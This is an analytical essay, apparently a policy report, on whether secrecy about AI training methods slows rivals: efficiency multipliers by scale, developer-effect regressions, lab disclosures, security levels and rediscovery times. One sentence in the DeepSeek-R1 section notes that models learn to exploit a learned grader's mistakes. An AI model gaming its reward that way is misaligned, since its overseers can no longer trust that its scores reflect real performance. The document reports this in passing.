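Efficiency gains were far smaller at small scale. For a model as good as a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, the measured improvements, combined with rough estimates for data, tokenizers and mixtures of experts, give a gain of about 76-fold. Epoch AI's 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than small developers have.

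But the compute-poor actors who matter here are not small in this sense. One H100 performs 10^16 operations in less than a minute. A group with 16 of them could perform 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, about 15 times the amount in the 2023 estimate, and would get at least the full 352-fold benefit of the transformer. Both large gains are also public, and nobody can make them secret again.

How the follower's gain from a new method compares with the leader's depends on how much the multiplier rises between their scales. Mixture-of-experts training offers a rough guide. Tian and colleagues fitted an equation that gives a multiplier of about 10 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and 18 at 10^26 for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts for each token. The follower would get more than half of the leader's multiplier, if the equation holds that far beyond the experiments it was fitted to.

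Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) accepts that scale matters but questions the size of the effect. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends them by about five orders of magnitude, and the scale dependence might change over that range. Capabilities also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. However, Ho and colleagues assumed that progress was equally large at every scale when they estimated a sixfold yearly fall in compute. They left testing that assumption to later work, so their figure could be too high for small developers.

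Methods may favor large scale partly because the companies that developed them were scaling up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. A developer stuck at 10 would look for methods that this formula leaves out, ones that get more from small training runs, as university researchers already do. A leader's secrecy cannot prevent that, although it can deny the developer a head start.

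### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they need scale. Compute-independent innovations help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt in small training runs but help a lot in large ones.

They used earlier publications to estimate multipliers of 20 to 50 for the transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They class all three as compute-dependent. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words, are compute-independent and had multipliers of only about 1.7 each.

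They then trained two sizes of a GPT-2-style model for 50,000 steps with different methods and compared how quickly each version reached a given prediction error.

| Method | Class | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
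| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a trained model runs. FlashAttention made training 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast by moving less data within the chip, without reducing the number of operations.

The compute-dependent methods harmed the smaller model more than the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined multiplier of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so in this test they favored the smaller developer. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both finished with a lower error than the baseline, so by the study's definition their multipliers should be above 1, but the reported ones are not. The experiment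 used only two model sizes, both tiny, so it supports the general distinction between the two kinds of method better than it supports any particular number.

A compute-dependent method can still help at a scale that a group with a few chips can easily reach, as Li and colleagues showed with small mixture-of-experts models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow the largest advances but could not stop progress through compute-independent ones.

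### Methods that favor smaller developers

Better data may help small models most. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, six years of improvements in data gave a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer with an old recipe could still benefit from a new dataset.

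Patel and Han suggest that poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a large model, which then has to train on the same text repeatedly. Apple's experiments are consistent with this, since the best share of text to keep rose with compute. Patel and Han think better recipes mainly made very large training runs possible by preventing instability and memory shortages, a benefit that experiments at 10^19 FLOP cannot show. Their tests were also easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, so the factor of 12 may not apply to harder skills.

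*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds the largest technical gains below the frontier. The compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period the paper covers, through both shared and proprietary advances. Growth in compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier.

These findings are compatible with scale dependence, because a leader can use a large model to improve a small one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its parent model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation mostly has an access effect, since the student needs a stronger teacher. In an early 2025 essay on DeepSeek's training methods, Epoch AI contrasted distillation with the innovations in DeepSeek-V3, which should improve even the largest models and so also have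 a strong performance effect. The basic technique of distillation is public, so a developer that wants to withhold its benefits has to restrict access to its models' outputs.

### Whether smaller developers catch up anyway

Diminishing returns might let smaller developers draw close to the leaders whatever the leaders do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument with the equation

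loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

where C is effective compute. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective every year and training methods 2.8 times as efficient, for both developers.

The gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but most of its extra compute produces improvements too small to matter much.

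This result assumes that the smaller developer gets every improvement in methods. Changing only that assumption in their equation gives the following gaps:

| Yearly improvement in methods available to the smaller developer | Largest gap in loss | When it occurs | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (all public) | 0.20 | Year 3.3 | 0.09 |
| 1.7-fold (about half public, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.34 | Year 4.1 | 0.21 |
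| None (all private) | 0.55 | Year 5.8 | 0.49 |

If all progress in methods were private, the gap after ten years would be more than five times as large as if all of it were public. Even the last row assumes that the smaller developer can keep buying better chips, which export controls may prevent.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that keeping progress private could slow smaller developers substantially, but argue that the gap would still close in the long run, provided that some progress remains shared.

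The evidence that convergence has begun is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that the gap between models that are cheap to use and the best models had narrowed quickly on a broad knowledge test. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, as a stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they called those data inconclusive. The second comparison is more relevant to who can train a capable model, because a low price may also reflect distillation or a company's willingness to lose money.

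Whether the gap closes also depends on how capability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that it must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. On many measures without a limit, it never closes. For example, a model that makes an error in 1 percent of steps completes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time and has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate raises its success rate on the ten-step task only to 95 percent, but doubles the length of task it has an even chance of completing, to about 138 steps.

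Some dangerous capabilities follow the pattern in the first figure. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement adds less. Smaller developers will probably reach that point eventually, so secrecy can only delay this. The value of other capabilities depends on staying ahead of an opponent, such as finding weaknesses in software faster than its defenders can repair them. A leader with more compute could stay ahead in these indefinitely, and keeping its methods private would add to its lead.

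### Which secrets would matter most

A small group would gain most from methods that already work at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, especially recipes for selecting, rewriting and generating training data. It would gain almost nothing from knowing how to keep 100,000 chips working together. Secrecy about data could therefore slow the group down, but only if private recipes are much better than public ones. The group can also use its own chips to test new ideas about data.

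A state under export controls can use nearly every method the leaders use. A method that improves efficiency only above 10^25 FLOP would help China, which can assemble large enough clusters, but not a group with 16 chips. Such a method is also hard to find without spare compute because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it may look unimpressive in small experiments. If a state has enough compute for one training run of 10^25 FLOP, testing ten candidate methods at 10^24 each would use as much again. A proven recipe would save that compute and greatly reduce the risk that the main run fails. Keeping a method secret would therefore hinder such a state most when leaders can verify the method only through large-scale experiments.

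## How much of the gain stays with one developer

Secrecy can hold back only the gains that one developer has and others lack. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, three MIT researchers tried to measure those gains. They used test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how far each developer's models scored above what their compute and release date would predict.

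### Four sources of performance

The main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The researchers corrected each score for guessing and converted it to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the corrected score as a fraction. A score of 50 percent becomes 0, and a score of 73 percent becomes about 1. They then fitted the equation

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

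where C is training compute in FLOP. After the constant, the equation has four components:

- The compute term measures scale. Ten times as much compute raises a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.
- The period effect measures shared progress. It is the same for every model released in one of three periods, whoever made it.
- The developer effect is the "secret sauce". It is the same for every model from one company.
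- The model effect is whatever the other three leave unexplained.

An effect of x corresponds to a compute-efficiency multiplier of 10^(x/0.79). The effect for the last period is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score. That is an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year for pretraining.

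The same conversion gives each major developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. These multipliers follow from the published coefficients:

| Developer | Multiplier over small developers | Statistically significant at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
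| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

The headline 61-fold difference is between Nvidia and the small developers. The largest difference among the major companies, between Nvidia and DeepSeek, is about 27-fold.

The ranking does not match how secretive the companies are. Nvidia and Microsoft released the weights of many of their small models, and Alibaba, which also releases weights, ranks slightly ahead of Google. The estimates for the most secretive companies are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 550, so the data do not show that it used compute better than a small developer did.

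Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After adjusting for compute and release date, the researchers found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Some of these models were probably built for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test. But the gap also suggests that a company's efficiency depends on the details of each training run as well as on a recipe it can reuse.

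### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent. The best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent and took an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. In the regression, compute accounts for 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the second's. The researchers summarize this as 80 to 90 percent and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without superior access to compute. If so, a leading company's private methods would matter much less to a rival state than its chips.

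Methods mattered more for small models. The researchers looked for the model from a major developer that scored 15 percent with the least compute. Early in the period it was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. Shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5, and the difference between Nvidia's and Google's developer effects a factor of about 10. These factors multiply to more than 50 partly because Minitron also scored slightly higher.

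Private and shared gains therefore appear about equally important for small, efficient models, which a group with few chips could train. But this result comes from comparing two models at a low score, and the private half is just the gap between two companies' averages.

### What the estimates can hide

The frontier result depends on a questionable way of counting compute. The researchers multiplied six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which gave 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. That figure is about 18 times too high because it counts all of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The regression therefore attributes to scale a gain that came from DeepSeek's sparse design, which helps explain why one of the most efficient developers of the time is at the bottom of the table.

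The error can change the conclusion. The log-odds rose by about 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73 percent. With a slope of 0.79, extra compute accounts for about 80 percent of that rise using the published compute figures, but only about a quarter when compute is calculated from active parameters. These shares are rough because a full correction would also change the slope.

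GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain for a different reason. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the researchers used outside estimates for GPT-4.5 and 15 other models. Their figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is about 40 times California's threshold. With that figure, the regression can fit the model's score only if it treats GPT-4.5 as roughly 40 times less efficient, relative to OpenAI's usual standard, than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. An inflated compute estimate is a simple explanation. The researchers still found that scale dominated when they repeated the analysis without the 16 models, but the best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is overstated.

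Kaplan, who knows Anthropic's actual compute figures, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. The MIT estimate is thus weak evidence that private methods matter little at the frontier, especially for models released since.

For small models, the developer effect may reflect distillation. The researchers count "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce, but the compute figure for a student leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP listed in the study would cover only about 100 billion tokens of training, far too few to train such a model from scratch. Nvidia also published the procedure, so much of the "private" half of the fiftyfold reduction was never secret. Other developers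 still needed a suitable teacher, but anyone could get one by downloading an open-weight model.

Companies may also prepare models for particular tests. When the researchers replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5 to 11, and the gap between models of the same developer rose from 41 to 186. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A company that does this will look efficient on the test without having a better general method.

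The sample of 809 models is also less varied than its size suggests. Only 122 came from the ten major developers, and many of the rest are adapted versions of the same base models. The researchers generally assigned each adapted version the same compute as its base model. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. The study therefore covers the period before long reasoning became standard, and it assumes that each company's advantage stayed constant throughout.

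### What the leading companies withhold

American companies have published less since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. In 2026 Anthropic attributed its Mythos model's unusually large jump in capability to advances by human researchers, but did not publish the details.

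The best evidence of how much a company now withholds is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

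Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other companies speed up. METR could say where a redaction affected its findings, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

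METR's public findings suggest that the private gain is substantial. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the acceleration must come from better methods, better data or more productive research. METR thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, roughly 80 percent by a subjective estimate. Anthropic has published little about the resulting training methods, so most of these gains probably start out private.

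However, competitors may also know a method that a company keeps private. OpenAI's pretraining results also began to improve much faster in early 2026, and the two companies may have found some of the same methods independently. A method known to three leading companies gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it may still be out of reach for a state or small group with less compute. The MIT regression compares each company with small developers, so such a method would raise the developer effects of all three. A large developer effect therefore does not show that a company has a method its main competitors lack.

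Some of the withheld information is about the pace of research rather than the methods. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

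### What they still publish

The leading companies now publish more about their results than about how they achieved them. OpenAI and Anthropic released their pretraining loss curves in November and December 2026. Kaplan noted that companies rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems and data.

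A loss curve shows rivals what is possible but not how to achieve it. The curve alone is also not enough to calculate the private multiplier, which requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. For most of its 2026 models, Anthropic has said only that training took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Companies that release model weights still disclose detailed methods. DeepSeek's technical reports and Nvidia's training recipes are the fullest examples, and OpenAI revealed the architecture of its GPT-OSS models by making them available to download. A secret method's advantage depends on how much more efficient it is than these public methods. If a private method makes training ten times as efficient as it was in 2024, but public methods have since become five times as efficient, the developer has only a twofold advantage.

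### Secrets kept for profit and secrets kept for safety

White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of the British House of Commons on December 4 that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish gave the same two reasons for the redactions after METR published its assessment. Avoiding the acceleration of other developers could be a safety reason, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to slow the pace of AI development. Any company would also want to avoid speeding up its competitors.

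The committee had asked for the unredacted report. White refused, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. Byrne accepted that Anthropic might have grounds not to publish the material, but argued that the company could still share it with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

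A company's motive for keeping a method secret doesn't change how much the secrecy hinders the outsiders it keeps out, but it does affect who they are. A commercial secret is aimed mainly at the strongest competitors. A company acting for safety could share a method with a regulator, or even with a competitor that followed the same precautions, because neither would be likely to misuse it. Refusing a request to share a method in confidence doesn't prove a commercial motive, since each additional person who knows the secret might leak it. But if a company refused every such request, its secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking its safety claims.

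The motive for secrecy also affects when a company publishes a method. Once its main competitors have the method, the company loses little by publishing it and may gain prestige and attract researchers. For a group with 16 H100s, the same method might still be several years ahead of anything it could develop alone. Keeping the method secret would then serve safety but earn the company nothing. Nvidia has an incentive to publish from the start, because customers buy more of its chips when they know how to train on them.

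Companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Asking them to keep secrets for safety would add protection mainly for what they would otherwise publish: older methods, technical reports that accompany open-weight models, and recipes that help sell chips or cloud services. Companies also have the least financial reason to protect these methods.

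## How long a secret training method stays secret

A secret training method hinders other developers only until it leaks, someone else finds it or a better method replaces it. Its shelf life is the time until the first of these happens. In RAND's report on protecting AI methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. Nobody seems to have measured shelf life across a large sample of methods, so the evidence comes from expert judgment, court cases and a few secrets with known dates.

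### What makes a method hard to hold

The RAND team identifies four properties that affect how easily a method escapes:

- Size: one person can memorize a trick that fits in a few sentences, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: the risk grows with the number of employees who need the method for their work.
- Medium: a method may exist in code, documents, slides and researchers' memories all at once, and each needs its own protection.
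- Observability: outsiders can infer some methods from how a finished model behaves, while others leave no visible trace.

A valuable method can still be hard to keep secret. Someone could have learned even the transformer's attention mechanism from an overheard phone call. A large engineering system is harder to steal, though many engineers need access to it.

A thief gains more from a training method that works well on other models and chips. The method can improve every later model the thief trains, whereas a stolen model is useful immediately but stays as it is. Applying the method still requires enough compute, data and skilled staff, but a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them.

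### People as the main channel

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and identified 44 ways to obtain a method without authorization. The experts were most concerned about people. Employees may reveal a method in conversation or at a conference without realizing it is sensitive, and former employees take their knowledge with them. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of these weaknesses. They were judging what is feasible, so their ratings do not measure how often leaks occur.

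The best-documented criminal case involves Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Ding began copying confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was recruiting him. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, involving thousands of pages.

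On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft counts. On September 1 Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

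Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still yielded thousands of pages, so an insider doesn't need much skill to take a great deal. But the files concerned chips and the software that runs Google's data centers. The case provides little evidence about how quickly a more efficient training method would leak, or whether the recipients could have used it.

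Civil law gives companies limited help when the secret is in an employee's head. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. After Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, xAI filed a narrower complaint about a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, gave during OpenAI's recruitment process. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted xAI's methods for reinforcement learning and post-training.

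Lin dismissed that complaint too, on June 15, and did not allow xAI to file another. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that the question alone does not imply an attempt to obtain secrets. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing. The ruling did not establish that OpenAI obtained any method, but it shows how hard it is to hold a competitor liable for what a recruit might say. California also voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

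### What protection costs in daily work

RAND's framework has five security levels, each designed for a stronger attacker. The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Very little |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
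| 3 | Crime groups and insiders | $1 million | Staff cannot use their own devices for research, and the company monitors unusual behavior |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | $10 million | Strict rules govern travel, remote work, publications and social media |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | $1 billion | All work on protected methods takes place at approved sites, and staff may have to live there |

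The main principle at the higher levels is compartmentalization, or dividing research so that few people know a complete method. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This seriously hampers AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas about data, model design and hardware.

The RAND team thinks leading developers could start introducing level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 could take years to prepare and might require government help. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Even the strictest level only slows leaks, and it cannot stop outsiders from discovering the same method themselves.

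### How much compute rediscovery takes

If new methods came only from enormous experiments, few outsiders could rediscover them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested this premise on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips when the paper reported it.

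The original transformer paper used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and do not require a full training run to check. Barnett's list gives the following counts for different limits on the total operations available for each innovation:

| Limit on operations | Innovations within the limit |
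|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16 H100s for a year | 35 of 36 |

Barnett also found that a hardware cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Of the 23 whose hardware needs are known, seven clearly needed more than 16 H100s. All seven are ways of dividing training among many chips, which a group with 16 chips would hardly need.

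The experiments reported for all 36 methods add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform them in less than half a day, while 16 H100s would take more than seven years. A small group could therefore rediscover a few methods but not all of them. Compute would barely limit rediscovery by a large state, and Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow research into new methods.

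These totals leave out failed experiments and often the later work needed to confirm that a method holds up at scale. Even if the true totals were a hundred times higher, the large cluster would still need only about six weeks. A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only published methods. The methods that companies keep private may take the most compute to find.

Research is also taking more compute. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute to develop, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is five years' work for 16 H100s. Small groups could still look for methods that need less testing, but new secrets would probably be harder for them to rediscover than older ones.

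Seven of the 36 innovations came from academic groups, so useful ideas do not come only from companies with the largest clusters. But a developer with enough compute to test an idea may still not think of it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found persistent differences between developers, and its MIT researchers infer that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

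### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Outsiders can find a secret method much more easily once they know that it works. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

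OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the general approach of using reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve its chain of reasoning. It also showed that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. The company published several examples of the reasoning but no algorithm or training data. It hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

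DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on January 20, 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). That was 130 days after the o1 announcement. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November, ten weeks after that announcement. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is simple. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model and repeated these steps:

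1. The model writes 16 answers to a question that has a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem.
2. A program rewards answers that are correct and in the required format.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group, using the formula advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

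If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns one point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew much longer without anyone telling it to write more.

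DeepSeek had published this algorithm before o1 appeared. Its researchers learned from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning was worth a large investment, that progress would continue as they added compute, and what score to aim for. They still had to work out how to set the rewards. They chose simple rules over a neural network that grades answers, because models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes. Moonshot AI published a similar approach within days of R1's release, which suggests that several teams could solve the remaining problem.

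This interval is an imperfect measure of how long rediscovery takes. OpenAI and a Trump adviser alleged, without disclosing specific evidence, that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs (O'Brien and Chan, 2025, *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*). DeepSeek may also have started work before September. OpenAI also had the secret before it released the product. Press reports described an internal reasoning project, Q*, in November 2023, 14 months before R1. A company can keep a method secret for longer by not selling the result, but it then gives up the revenue.

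DeepSeek then ended the secret for everyone by publishing its method. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), AI researcher Huan Sun says almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1. A single company that catches up and publishes can therefore reveal a method that every company ahead of it has kept secret, even to small groups that could not have found it themselves.

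### Two secrets from cryptography

Some technical secrets in cryptography lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, while only the holder of a separate private key can read it. Academics in the United States reinvented it a few years later, but GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

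IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. The technique encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to work out the key. IBM strengthened DES against it but kept the reason secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in 1994.

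| Secret | Private discovery | Public discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The encryption method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

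AI companies are unlikely to match these intervals. GCHQ's staff faced criminal penalties for disclosure and had no competitors recruiting them. Few people outside governments studied cryptography in the 1970s, whereas thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train AI. GCHQ also made little use of its invention at the time, so outsiders had no working product from which to learn that it was possible.

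DES is the more useful comparison because its design was public, yet for years nobody in the open literature recognized the attack it resisted. A data recipe or a trick for keeping training stable could be similarly hard to infer from a finished model. But the advantage it gives would probably not last 16 years, because a better training method would replace it much sooner. These examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the secrets that lasted and never hear of those that remain hidden.

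A method that produces a conspicuous new ability will therefore probably stay secret for only months after the developer releases a model with that ability. An efficiency improvement that outsiders can't see could stay secret longer, perhaps a year or more, if few employees know it and competitors have no strong reason to look for something similar. The second estimate is much less certain, because the most successful AI secrets are still secret and so are missing from the evidence.

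### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can run experiments could shorten how long a method stays secret by making it easier to rediscover. A follower could use them to test many possible explanations for a competitor's results, and most of the innovations in Barnett's sample took little compute to test. But the leading companies have the best systems first. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, and a follower without equally good models could not speed up as much.

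*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two competing countries with an equation that can represent both effects:

follower's rate of progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, and secrecy lowers it. If both countries' research speeds stay constant and the leader's is higher, the gap settles at a size where the follower advances as fast as the leader. The follower's lag in years is then

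lag = (1 − follower's research speed / leader's research speed) / δ

The table applies this simplified version to made-up speeds. One unit of progress is what the leader originally achieved in a year.

| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | δ | Lag | Gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 year | 1 |
| AI doubles only the leader's speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 3 |
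| AI doubles both speeds | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 year | 2 |
| AI doubles both speeds and δ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 1 |

In the third case, the lag is still a year, but the follower is missing twice as much progress. In the last case, methods stay secret for half as long, and the gap is the same size as at the start. Secrecy matters more when research is fast because each month of delay holds back more improvement, but governments get no extra time to respond.

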